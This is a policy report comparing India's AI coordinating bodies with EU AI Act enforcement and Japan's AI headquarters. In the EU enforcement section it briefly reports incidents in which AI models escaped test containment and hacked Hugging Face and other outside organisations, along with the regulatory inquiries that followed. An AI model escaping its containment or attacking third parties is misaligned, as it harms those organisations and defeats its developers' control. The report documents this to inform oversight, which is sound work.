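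The ETG's influence also comes largely from its place in the spending process, since ministries must appear before it to get their money. Neither the Guidelines nor the white paper gave the AIGG a similar point of control, and regulators can write most of their rules without the cabinet's permission. A PSA chairing the AIGG would therefore have had much less power than one chairing the ETG.

#### What a minister can do

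Vaishnaw is a stronger chair than the PSA for most of the AIGEG's tasks because he can take a bill to the cabinet, approve rules under the Information Technology Act and commit MeitY's budget, and the PSA can do none of these. He is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, as IAPP noted, so he can make promises on behalf of three ministries.

He has authority only over those ministries. The secretaries from telecommunications, science and finance answer to other ministers, so a dispute with one of them would have to go to the cabinet or the prime minister. He may also have little time for the AIGEG, since he has three ministries to run.

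The minister is a poor choice of chair when the subject is MeitY. The AIGEG oversees national initiatives on AI governance, many of which MeitY runs, and looks for gaps in laws that MeitY administers. A PSA serving as chair could have asked why the ministry had not filled the seats on the Data Protection Board. Sood, the current PSA, is instead an ordinary member and would have to raise that question with Vaishnaw, who is both the chair and the minister responsible.

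MeitY could have kept some of the advantages of both arrangements by having the PSA chair the TPEC. The minister would still have led the coordinating body, and the experts could have reached it without going through the ministry's secretary.

#### The case for the prime minister

A retired senior civil servant from Punjab rejected both options. In ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), he called for a Supreme AI Council under the prime minister, which would issue binding frameworks for deployment and settle disputes between ministries. The AIGEG would carry out the council's decisions and monitor the results. He wanted defence, education, industry and academic researchers to have permanent seats on both bodies, and argued that occasional consultation was no substitute.

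His main complaint was that the AIGEG cannot compel anyone. It cannot make a reluctant ministry change its training programmes, or reverse a purchase that replaces workers with software. "Coordination without coercive authority produces reports, not results," he wrote. He described the convener as an official of joint-secretary level, but the memorandum names the secretary, who is two grades higher and can get a quicker answer from other ministries. This weakens his complaint slightly, but it still holds because even a secretary cannot give orders to another ministry.

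It is less clear that a council under the prime minister would solve the problem. The prime minister could settle a quarrel between two ministers, but the council would still need a statute to bind private companies or override an independent regulator. The council might also meet rarely. NITI Aayog's governing council, which the prime minister chairs, has met about once a year, and a ministry choosing a supplier cannot wait that long. Most decisions would still fall to the AIGEG, whose members could settle them more easily if they knew the prime minister would hear an appeal.

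## What the government has done since April 2026

Two news searches and three web searches in early December 2026, one of them for ministers' replies in Parliament, found no report of a meeting, decision, guideline or advice from either the AIGEG or the TPEC. The searches did not cover the websites of MeitY and Parliament or ministers' December replies, so they could have missed a notice there.

Both bodies may have met in private, since MeitY did not require them to publish anything. The AIGEG could have discussed India's diplomatic position several times without outsiders knowing. But guidelines meant to hold companies accountable only work if companies can read them, so the group has probably not issued any. It has probably not finished sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" either, because ministries would need to see the list.

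S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said in July that ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions on where and how to use AI, IAPP reported. Sorting them at ten minutes each would take the AIGEG 127 hours, far more than its ministers and senior officials can spare. Someone else would have to do most of the sorting, and the group has no staff of its own.

The government does publish progress on other parts of its AI programme, and it could publish a one-page account of the AIGEG's first months too. In late July, it told Parliament that it was supporting 13 projects on responsible AI, in areas such as deepfake detection and bias, and had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions.

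The AIGEG's vice-chair also had a chance to explain the group's thinking in Parliament. Manish Tewari, an MP, asked whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as "intermediaries" under the Information Technology Act, a question that Ravindran's committee had wanted the coordinating body to examine. Jitin Prasada, who is vice-chair because he is the junior IT minister, replied that the answer depended on the service, what the AI system did and which provisions applied. His reply is legally careful and may well be correct, but it is little help to a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot.

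### Regulators working without the group

In early June, the RBI gave banks and other firms it supervises until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). On 5 June, RBI deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman said that discussions with the government about such models were under way at the RBI and in an inter-regulatory forum, according to IAPP.

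Some regulators without seats on the AIGEG are therefore already coordinating on AI in another forum. If that forum consists of financial regulators, as seems likely, it can deal with a risk that banks and insurers share. It would be less useful against the cloned-voice attack described earlier, because the weak point there was a telecom operator's help desk.

Companies still have to follow each authority separately. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide to developments up to 1 July, has one section each for MeitY, the Competition Commission, SEBI, the RBI and CERT-In, and another for courts and all other bodies.

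### How officials came round to an AI law

In December 2025, Krishnan still wanted to avoid a new law unless absolutely necessary, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. By late April, the unnamed officials who spoke to Aryan expected the AIGEG to press for a unified legal framework for AI companies. One argued that the existing rules for internet companies were not enough because AI presents different challenges. Aryan's article, published 16 days after MeitY created the group, is evidence of what some officials wanted, but it does not show that the group had discussed a law.

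The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for a new AI law on 11 June, arguing that Parliament had passed the Information Technology Act in 2000 for a very different world. On 3 July, Krishnan said that existing law had coped with early problems such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said that officials could prepare a draft but that he could not comment on when it would come out, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

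Six days later, he said the government would start consulting interested groups and drafting. He wanted "guardrails that AI platforms must follow" without stifling innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He also said the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models.

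Aryan's officials were right about the direction of policy, but it is less clear whether the AIGEG influenced it. Vaishnaw chairs the group and heads the ministry, so he could have taken the idea from either one to the other.

The most detailed account of the law's possible contents comes second-hand from *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), an article by the exam-coaching site Anantam IAS that summarises an Indian Express report of 22 July. According to that report, MeitY was studying a standalone statute that might limit how far AI agents can act on their own, require consent for synthetic copies of a person's face or voice, allocate liability for models, and provide regulatory sandboxes for high-impact uses. MeitY had not released a draft bill, so any of this could change.

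MeitY had reportedly asked its own cyber laws division to look for gaps in the law, a task the AIGEG and the TPEC also have. The division is probably better equipped for detailed legal work than a group of busy ministers and officials, or an expert committee with no named lawyer. But its staff will naturally start with MeitY's own statutes and may not notice, for example, that a private lender could treat applicants from one region unfairly without breaking any law. The AIGEG would be more likely to catch such a gap if it asked every ministry and regulator for a list of gaps.

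### The consultation paper

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. The paper would form the basis for regulation and cover safety, security, retraining and the prevention of harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), which mentions the AIGEG only as background. IANS reported that Vaishnaw said he would "request the department" to produce the paper, so the work apparently fell to MeitY's staff.

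"A bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry," he said, rather than describing a conventional system of government enforcement. He could have meant voluntary codes, or technical controls that the law would require companies to build. The difference matters to anyone harmed by a company that does neither, because the company would be breaking the law only if the controls were required.

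Vaishnaw also announced that only startups and other companies approved by the government would be able to bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. This may have an effect sooner than a law, because MeitY could make incident reporting or independent testing a condition of approval. The AIGEG could usefully advise on those conditions, since its members include the secretaries of several departments that buy technology.

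Fifteen days later, Vaishnaw put more weight on legislation. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him as saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that demanded a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he was speaking at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi and that the consultation paper would seek the views of citizens and industry. This is consistent with his first speech, in which he said that a law *alone* could not regulate AI. But the timetable had become vaguer, from 30 days to the "coming weeks".

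The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was still delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. The newspaper mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption as background, but did not report that the ministry had given encryption as a reason.

MeitY's reason is plausible because AI advanced quickly in 2026. A paper that dealt mainly with deepfakes could look dated within weeks if new models made cyberattacks much easier. But the models will keep improving, so the same reason could justify a delay at almost any time. A consultation paper is also easier to revise than a bill, so MeitY could publish its questions now and add a chapter on advanced models later.

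The delay also concerns a subject on which MeitY already has advisers, since its memorandum tasks the TPEC with providing "inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI". Krishnan chairs the committee and could put the question to it at short notice. Publishing the answer would help companies and the public understand what had changed since October.

### What a law could change for the two bodies

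Officials have talked about what a law might require of AI companies, but in their reported statements they have not said whether it would mention the AIGEG or the TPEC.

Commentators have gone further, though none of their ideas is a government plan. IAPP's columnist asked how a central law could bring structure to a growing collection of principles, institutions, sectoral requirements and court decisions. The Internet Freedom Foundation's objection to the lack of a statutory mandate and the proposal for a council under the prime minister also imply a need for more formal central governance.

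Some of the most useful changes would not need a law.

| Possible change | Does it need an Act of Parliament? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis for the AIGEG | Yes | Stop a minister from abolishing or redesigning the group by memorandum |
| Power to demand information from companies | Yes | Let the government learn of failures that no existing rule covers |
| Seats for regulators | No | Let the RBI or SEBI object before the group settles a policy |
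| Publication of the TPEC's advice | No | Show whether MeitY followed it |

MeitY could add regulators to the AIGEG with another memorandum, but they could decline to attend. An Act could require them to attend and also state that the group's decisions do not bind them. The RBI would probably want that protection before it accepted a requirement to attend.

The power to demand information would make the largest practical difference. In the hypothetical case of the flawed credit model, an official with this power could have sent the vendor one letter legally requiring a list of its customers. The list would have identified all four lenders and any insurer using the model.

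This power need not go to the AIGEG. Its chair is responsible for promoting the AI industry. Industry associations have half the seats on the committee that advises it, so a vendor might reasonably fear that its trade secrets would reach competitors. Parliament could instead give the power to the IndiaAI Safety Institute or a new regulator, which would send the AIGEG only its findings. The Act would also need to limit what officials could ask for and let companies appeal.

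A statutory basis also has the drawback of being harder to change. If Parliament simply copied the April memoranda into an Act, only another Act could change MeitY's control over the advice that reaches the AIGEG. At present, a minister could quickly appoint an independent chair for the TPEC without legislation.

### The overdue copyright paper

The government's committee on AI and copyright is a simpler test of coordination because it belongs to another government department. The AIGEG could help it without affecting any regulator's independence or needing any power over companies.

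The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up the committee in April 2025 and published the committee's first working paper in early December 2025. It later gave the public an extra 30 days to comment, until 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. Members of the committee said it had promised the second paper two months after the first. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared the second paper by 4 October, about eight months after it was due.

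Comments on the first paper were still arriving in the month the second was due, so the original schedule was probably too optimistic. The AIGEG cannot be blamed for missing the deadline, which passed before the group existed. But since April its job has included overseeing issues that cut across sectors, and copyright in AI training affects news publishers, film studios, software companies and universities.

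While the committee was silent, the Delhi High Court addressed part of the question. The news agency Asian News International had sued OpenAI for using its reports to train ChatGPT. On 24 July, the court refused the agency interim relief. It found, provisionally, that the copyright law's fair dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of the reports for training, and that the agency had not shown that ChatGPT's answers substantially reproduced them. The court could still decide differently at the end of the case, so publishers and developers do not yet have a settled rule.

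The delay could also affect the AI law. If MeitY wants to allocate liability for models, its drafters need to know whether the government thinks developers are allowed to train on copyrighted works without permission. Otherwise, one department could propose an exemption for developers while the other proposes new duties for them.

The industry department has no seat on the AIGEG. The group could still invite the department's secretary, ask for a publication date, and arrange for the two departments to exchange drafts. There is no public sign that it has done so.

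### A request for another coordinating body

In October 2026, a parliamentary panel asked for a new technology coordination body. India already had the AIGEG for AI and the PSA's Empowered Technology Group (ETG) for expensive technology, so the request suggests that at least some legislators do not think these two are enough.

They may be right, but a new body would also have to coordinate with the others. Suppose the health ministry wanted to spend 600 crore rupees on an AI system that reads X-rays. The ETG would have to review the proposal because it costs more than 500 crore. The AIGEG might separately classify the system as "pilot". A third body could then recommend immediate deployment, and the ministry could choose whichever advice it preferred.

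The government could avoid this by linking the existing bodies' roles. For instance, the ETG could ask for the AIGEG's classification before reviewing a large AI purchase. Ministries already have to answer the ETG's comments to get their money, so they would have a reason to take the classification seriously. This would not need a new law or committee, but the AIGEG would first have to produce some classifications.

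## The European Union: coordination written into law

MeitY can redesign the AIGEG and the TPEC with another memorandum. Their counterparts in the European Union (EU) are based on the AI Act of 2024, and amending it requires the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The Act also gives some of the EU bodies power over companies, and neither Indian body has such power.

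### Who enforces what

The Act covers AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-5, which companies can build into many different systems. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk ones and requires disclosure for others. National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, alone enforces those for general-purpose models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls this division of enforcement a hybrid model.

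The Commission's AI Office does this work. It can request documents from developers and evaluate their models, and it prepares guidelines and codes of practice.

The AI Board is the closest counterpart to the AIGEG. Each of the 27 member states sends one representative, and the AI Office attends as an observer. The Board advises and coordinates but cannot give orders to a company or a national authority. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, governments compared their experience of appointing authorities and dealing with banned uses, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

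A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an advisory forum also give advice. The forum's members come from companies, civil society and universities, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a Portuguese analytics company to represent commercial members and one from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial members. Industry can therefore argue its case in the forum without having seats on the scientific panel.

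Each member state also names at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. It can inspect a company's documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

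In the earlier example of the flawed credit model, these powers would let an authority demand a correction directly from the vendor, because the Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and gives the vendor its own duties. In India, the RBI would have to go through the lenders. But the EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in 2026.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

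In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Companies that build AI into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, have until August 2028.

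The amendments also moved some enforcement from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or another company in its group, developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A model developer's own chatbot therefore falls under the AI Office, while a startup's chatbot built on the same model usually falls under a national authority.

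National authorities kept oversight of AI in several fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions. Even after deciding to centralise, legislators left AI in banks to the supervisors who already knew those banks. An Indian law could likewise leave AI in banks to the RBI.

### How the Commission chooses the experts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission must advertise the posts publicly and select for expertise, which can include fundamental rights and equality as well as engineering. It should appoint at least one person from each member state that has a suitable applicant, and no more than three from any one country. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Eleven of the current 60 come from elsewhere, including the Canadian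 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Experts serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent an employer or a government. During their term they may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each expert declares any interest that might compromise their independence, or appear to, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. Experts must update their declarations when circumstances change, and the secretariat publishes the declarations with the experts' CVs. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

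These rules leave some room for judgement. The Commission could accept or reject an expert whose research group tests models for a developer under contract, depending on how it reads the independence clause. Past employment at an AI company does not disqualify an expert, though the declaration should reveal it if it is relevant. Since the declarations are public, a journalist or a rival company can at least challenge the Commission's decision.

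The panel is more independent of industry than of the Commission, which appoints the members and assigns their tasks. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which also handles conflicts of interest. The members recommend a chair from among themselves, but the Commission makes the appointment. The Commission says the members nominated the current chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

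Two rules protect the experts from being ignored. The secretariat must publish their opinions and recommendations unless that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Members can also start work on a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without waiting for a request. But the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid.

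### From an expert's concern to a fine

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, for example that a new general-purpose model can plan attacks on hospital networks with little human help. It may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the "systemic risk" class, which covers powerful models with extra duties.

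| Step | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | Members of the panel | None; they can do so at any time |
| Seek the developer's documents first, if necessary | At least a third of the panel (20 of 60), then the AI Office | The AI Office answers within two weeks and explains any refusal |
| Send the alert | A majority of the panel (31 of 60) | The alert must give facts and reasons |
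| Take up the matter or close the alert | AI Office | Two weeks from receiving a complete alert |
| Request documents and information (article 91) | Commission | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate the model (article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Order a correction, a restriction or withdrawal from the market (article 93) | Commission | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
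| Impose a fine (article 101) | Commission | The developer can respond first, and can later go to the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving false information, denying access to a model or disobeying an order. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission does not need an alert to start proceedings.

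After an alert, the AI Office must decide whether to act, but it is not obliged to act. Under article 90, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but such passages do not create duties by themselves. In the hospital example, the AI Office would have to assess the alert and either pursue the matter or close it.

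The two-week limit can also stretch, because the AI Office can ask the experts for more information and the alert does not count as complete until they supply it. The rules require the office to give reasons when it refuses to seek a developer's documents, but not when it closes an alert. This omission is odd, since an unexplained decision to ignore 31 experts would be more worrying than a refused request for documents.

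If the office acts, it must first inform the Board, so all 27 governments learn of the alert. The secretariat then appoints up to three experts to advise on the measures. From this point the experts can only advise, and what happens next depends on the Commission's willingness to confront a large company.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

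The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He represents model developers, so he has a close view of the change. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on others' models.

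By October, the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, which may not include those still being tested.

The scientific panel held a special meeting about these incidents on 9 October. Its members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert, so the experts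 seem to have influenced the inquiry through ordinary cooperation. The formal alert is probably more useful as a last resort, for when the AI Office does not want to listen.

The Commission set the panel's rules in March 2025 and closed the call for candidates on 14 September, but appointed the experts only in June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Selecting 60 people by expertise, nationality and gender takes time, and a smaller panel would have been faster to fill.

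The AI Office is small for its task, since only a few dozen of its staff have to examine the work of companies with thousands of engineers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for the unit that would use the new powers.

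Critics of the Commission mostly want it to do more with the law it has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for the full sequence of measures, from evaluations to fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The second request seems more important, because fines cannot deter false declarations that nobody can detect.

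### Late national authorities and the dispute over centralisation

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed a national contact point for only eight of the 27. One version of the list had eight entries, three of which were still awaiting a final national decision.

Some large and wealthy countries were late. Germany's Federal Network Agency took charge only on 29 July 2026, when a national law came into force, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark had still not named a supervisor in early August, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). New disclosure duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, had just taken effect, but Danes had no national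 authority to complain to.

The EU may eventually have too many AI authorities. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* takes its figure from an initial EU list and warns of fragmentation. The figure warrants caution, because it is hard to reconcile with the missing contact points and probably includes many existing product-safety offices. Still, a country that divides the work among its regulators has to coordinate them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in March that governments were struggling to get regulators to cooperate across sectors and borders, with no easy solution. The EU therefore still has the problem that India created the AIGEG to solve, even though coordination in the EU has a basis in law.

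Delays like these strengthen the case for moving enforcement to the AI Office. Researchers whom Marcelin cites expect uneven enforcement because national authorities still handle most of it. A company might face a strict inspector in one country and none in the next. A single office can also hire a few specialists in advanced models, whereas 27 countries would compete for the same people.

The case against centralising is that a distant office knows less about how people use a system locally. An inspector in Lisbon is more likely than an official in Brussels to notice that a Portuguese employer's recruitment software rejects Brazilian applicants. Centralising also adds to the work of an office that critics already consider understaffed. Legislators tried to address this by having the Commission promise adequate staff and money, according to a European Parliament summary. The amendments divide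 the work sensibly, since a model's developer can explain its own chatbot better than anyone else, but whether the office gets enough staff depends on future budgets.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | The EU's answer |
|---|---|
| Who chairs? | A member state's representative chairs the Board. From the next meeting, expected in March 2027, members will elect the chair for two years. |
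| What is the legal basis? | The AI Act, with a Commission regulation for the details of the expert panel. |
| What can it order, and whom? | The Board can order nothing. The Commission can issue orders to developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities can do so for most AI systems. |
| Do regulators have seats? | Governments choose their representatives on the Board, so a regulator has no automatic seat. National authorities also cooperate within the Board's framework. |
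| How does it choose experts? | The Commission appoints them after a public call. They cannot work for AI providers, and their declarations of interest and most of their advice are public. |

The EU's arrangement differs most from India's in who chairs the coordinating body. A member state's representative chairs the Board, while the Commission runs the AI Office, so governments can discuss the office's work in a meeting that it does not lead. The AIGEG's members would have to discuss MeitY's work in a meeting chaired by MeitY's minister.

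### Is the structure too heavy for India?

There is a good case against India copying the EU's approach. India would first need a long statute and then enough inspectors to apply it. Several EU governments with far more money per citizen failed to name an authority on time. India has yet to fill its Data Protection Board, so a law creating several new bodies might only produce more unfilled posts. Companies would also have to prepare for duties without knowing who would enforce them or when, as happened in Europe.

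India also does not need all of these bodies. The AI Board exists largely because 27 countries enforce the same law, and each wants a say in how the others do it. India already has national regulators such as the RBI, which supervises banks in every state.

But India can copy the rules for experts without the rest of the Act. The Commission's regulation on the panel has only 20 articles, and many of them concern people who have agreed to give advice and the office that receives it. MeitY could adopt the most useful ones in a new memorandum:

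- It could appoint experts in a personal capacity after a public call, and publish their declarations of interest.
- The experts could recommend their own chair.
- A majority of them could send an alert to every member of the AIGEG at once, without the approval of MeitY's secretary.
- The AIGEG could have to reply within a fixed period and give its reasons, which would improve on the EU's rule.

The TPEC's membership would have to change as well. An alert would need four of the committee's six votes, so the two academics would have to win over two of the four members who represent MeitY and industry. They would probably not succeed if the alert concerned a large software company's product or a failure by MeitY. The industry associations could move to a separate forum, as in the EU. A panel of ten or twelve independent experts would then be small enough to appoint quickly.

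India could copy the coordination rules just as easily. MeitY could require its staff to tell all AIGEG members about an alert before the ministry acts on it, much as the AI Office must inform the Board. It could also let regulators ask the experts for help. In the EU, a national authority can request such help through the AI Office, which has two weeks to respond and must explain a refusal. The RBI might welcome this help when it examines a credit model, and would not have to give up any powers or sit on a minister's committee to get it.

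A memorandum cannot supply the second half of the European procedure. If Indian experts raised an alert about a bank's model, the AIGEG could pass it to the RBI, which can demand documents and order changes. If the alert concerned a general-purpose model from a foreign developer, the AIGEG could ask the company for its test results, but the company could refuse. India would need a statute to compel an answer, although a short one would be enough at first.

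## Japan and South Korea: coordination led by the head of government

Japan and South Korea, like the EU, have written their AI coordinating bodies into law, but in both countries the head of government chairs the body. The retired civil servant from Punjab who called for a council under India's prime minister proposed a similar arrangement. The Japanese and South Korean bodies both began work in September 2025, so there is now a little more than a year of evidence on whether ministries do what such a chair asks.

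### Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters

Japan's parliament passed the country's AI law in May 2025. Ten of the law's 28 main articles set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, according to the government's English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The prime minister chairs the headquarters. Its deputies are the chief cabinet secretary, who coordinates ministries on the prime minister's behalf, and the minister for AI strategy. All the other ministers are members, so its membership is more or less the same as the cabinet's. The Cabinet Office handles its business.

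Its main job is to draft the AI basic plan, which lists the measures the government should take. The prime minister submits the draft to the cabinet and publishes the plan once the cabinet approves it. The approval commits every minister to the plan, though ministers are unlikely to reject a draft they have just agreed on. India's AIGEG is also supposed to develop a strategy, but MeitY's memorandum does not require the cabinet to approve it.

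The AI law gives the headquarters only modest powers over ministries. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents, opinions and explanations, but no article lets it overrule a minister. The prime minister's power over other ministers comes from the constitution, which lets the prime minister dismiss any of them.

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba led the headquarters' first meeting on 12 September 2025, according to *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* (Sakamaki, 2025). The first plan followed in December. It gave priority to AI in robots and scientific research, and promised a stronger AI Safety Institute to evaluate systems, according to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). At the fifth meeting, on 10 July 2026, Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, announced that the headquarters had settled the draft of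 a second plan. The prime minister's office published her remarks in *人工知能戦略本部* (首相官邸, 2026).

#### What the government can ask of companies

Under article 7, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate with the measures" the government takes. The law sets no penalty for refusing. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds.

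Suppose the flawed credit model from the earlier example were in use in Japan. The government could study why the model rejected so many applicants from one region, advise the vendor to correct it and inform the lenders. The vendor would have a legal duty to cooperate but would pay no fine if it did nothing. Most vendors would probably comply anyway, since few banks want a supplier that ignores the government, but a company with no reputation to protect in Japan might not. As in India, only a regulator acting under another law could issue an order.

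The lack of penalties is deliberate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that the government wanted to encourage investment and experiments in a country that had fallen behind on both. In a one-page outline, Japan's Cabinet Office says the law is needed because Japan lags in developing and using AI and many citizens are concerned about AI. The headquarters therefore has to promote AI and contain its risks, as the AIGEG does.

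In July, Takaichi promised to review the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate powerful models. She also promised the safety institute more staff and functions. She did not say whether the revised law would include penalties.

#### The expert advisers

An expert panel advises on the basic plan and on how well the government is carrying it out. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the Cabinet Office presented three working groups at the panel's seventh meeting, on 26 October 2026 (*政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会*, 2026). A group of seven, including the legal scholar Joji Shishido, is to consider amending the AI law. A group of six, including the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, will choose indicators for the plan, and a group of five will study work, education and health.

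Company executives sit on the panel alongside academics, as they do on India's TPEC. One member, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, submitted a paper on using AI safely in important work. He recommended keeping everything from data storage to monitoring on a single platform, which is advice that serves the interests of a platform company. The Cabinet Office published the paper under his name, so readers can take his interest into account. MeitY has no duty to publish submissions from the industry associations on the TPEC under their names.

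### Robots, police permits and a second council

The July plan required several ministries to act together on robots. Takaichi told Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, to work with other ministries on a Japanese platform for developing "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, and on support for research, mass production and buyers. She also called for all ministries to thoroughly revise rules that do not take account of AI. The headquarters put funding and rules in a single plan, and Takaichi, who chairs it, publicly made Akazawa responsible for robots, though she gave him no deadline in her remarks.

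In August, the National Police Agency revised its criteria for permits to test walking robots on pavements, and the health ministry is considering whether one doctor could read screening images that now need two, 日本時事新聞 reported, citing the regulatory reform minister's progress paper. The police acted within weeks of Takaichi's instructions, but agencies rarely rewrite permit criteria that quickly, so the work probably began earlier and the headquarters may deserve little of the credit.

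In October, the cabinet created another body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which replaced an older council on digital reform. Its chairs are Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, and Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI. At its first meeting, on 22 October, ministers reported on instructions that Takaichi had given three weeks earlier, according to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). Kihara then told Furukawa to describe by the end of the year how AI should have changed government, industry and daily life by 2030, and to write principles for reforming regulation. He told Akazawa to produce an action plan to speed up adoption, also by the end of the year.

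Kihara also told Furukawa to review the AI law and strengthen the safety institute. Takaichi had announced both in July. Three months later, the government was still ordering the work, but it now had a working group to do part of it.

In the official minutes, Makiko Nakamuro, a Keio University professor who had served on the government's regulatory reform council, criticized "contradictory" decisions about physical AI. The ministry leading the investment encouraged companies to go ahead, but they could not get permission for field trials. She asked the government to make clear who was in charge when a subject fell under several ministries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). She spoke in the past tense, so some of what she described may predate the headquarters.

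Shishido wanted the government to collect information from AI developers, including reports required by law, and to publish its assessments quickly. Kyoko Yoshinaga, another Keio academic, was less critical of the present approach. She said that Japan's mix of voluntary guidelines and existing law had attracted attention abroad, but she too wanted a review of the laws on medicine, transport and workplace safety.

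Furukawa pointed to the working group on the AI law, which was a reasonable reply to Shishido, but Nakamuro's question about who is in command still lacks a clear answer. Japan now has a headquarters under the prime minister and a council under two of her ministers, and both deal with AI and regulation. The disagreement is at least public, because the council publishes its minutes as a rule and released these 11 days after the meeting.

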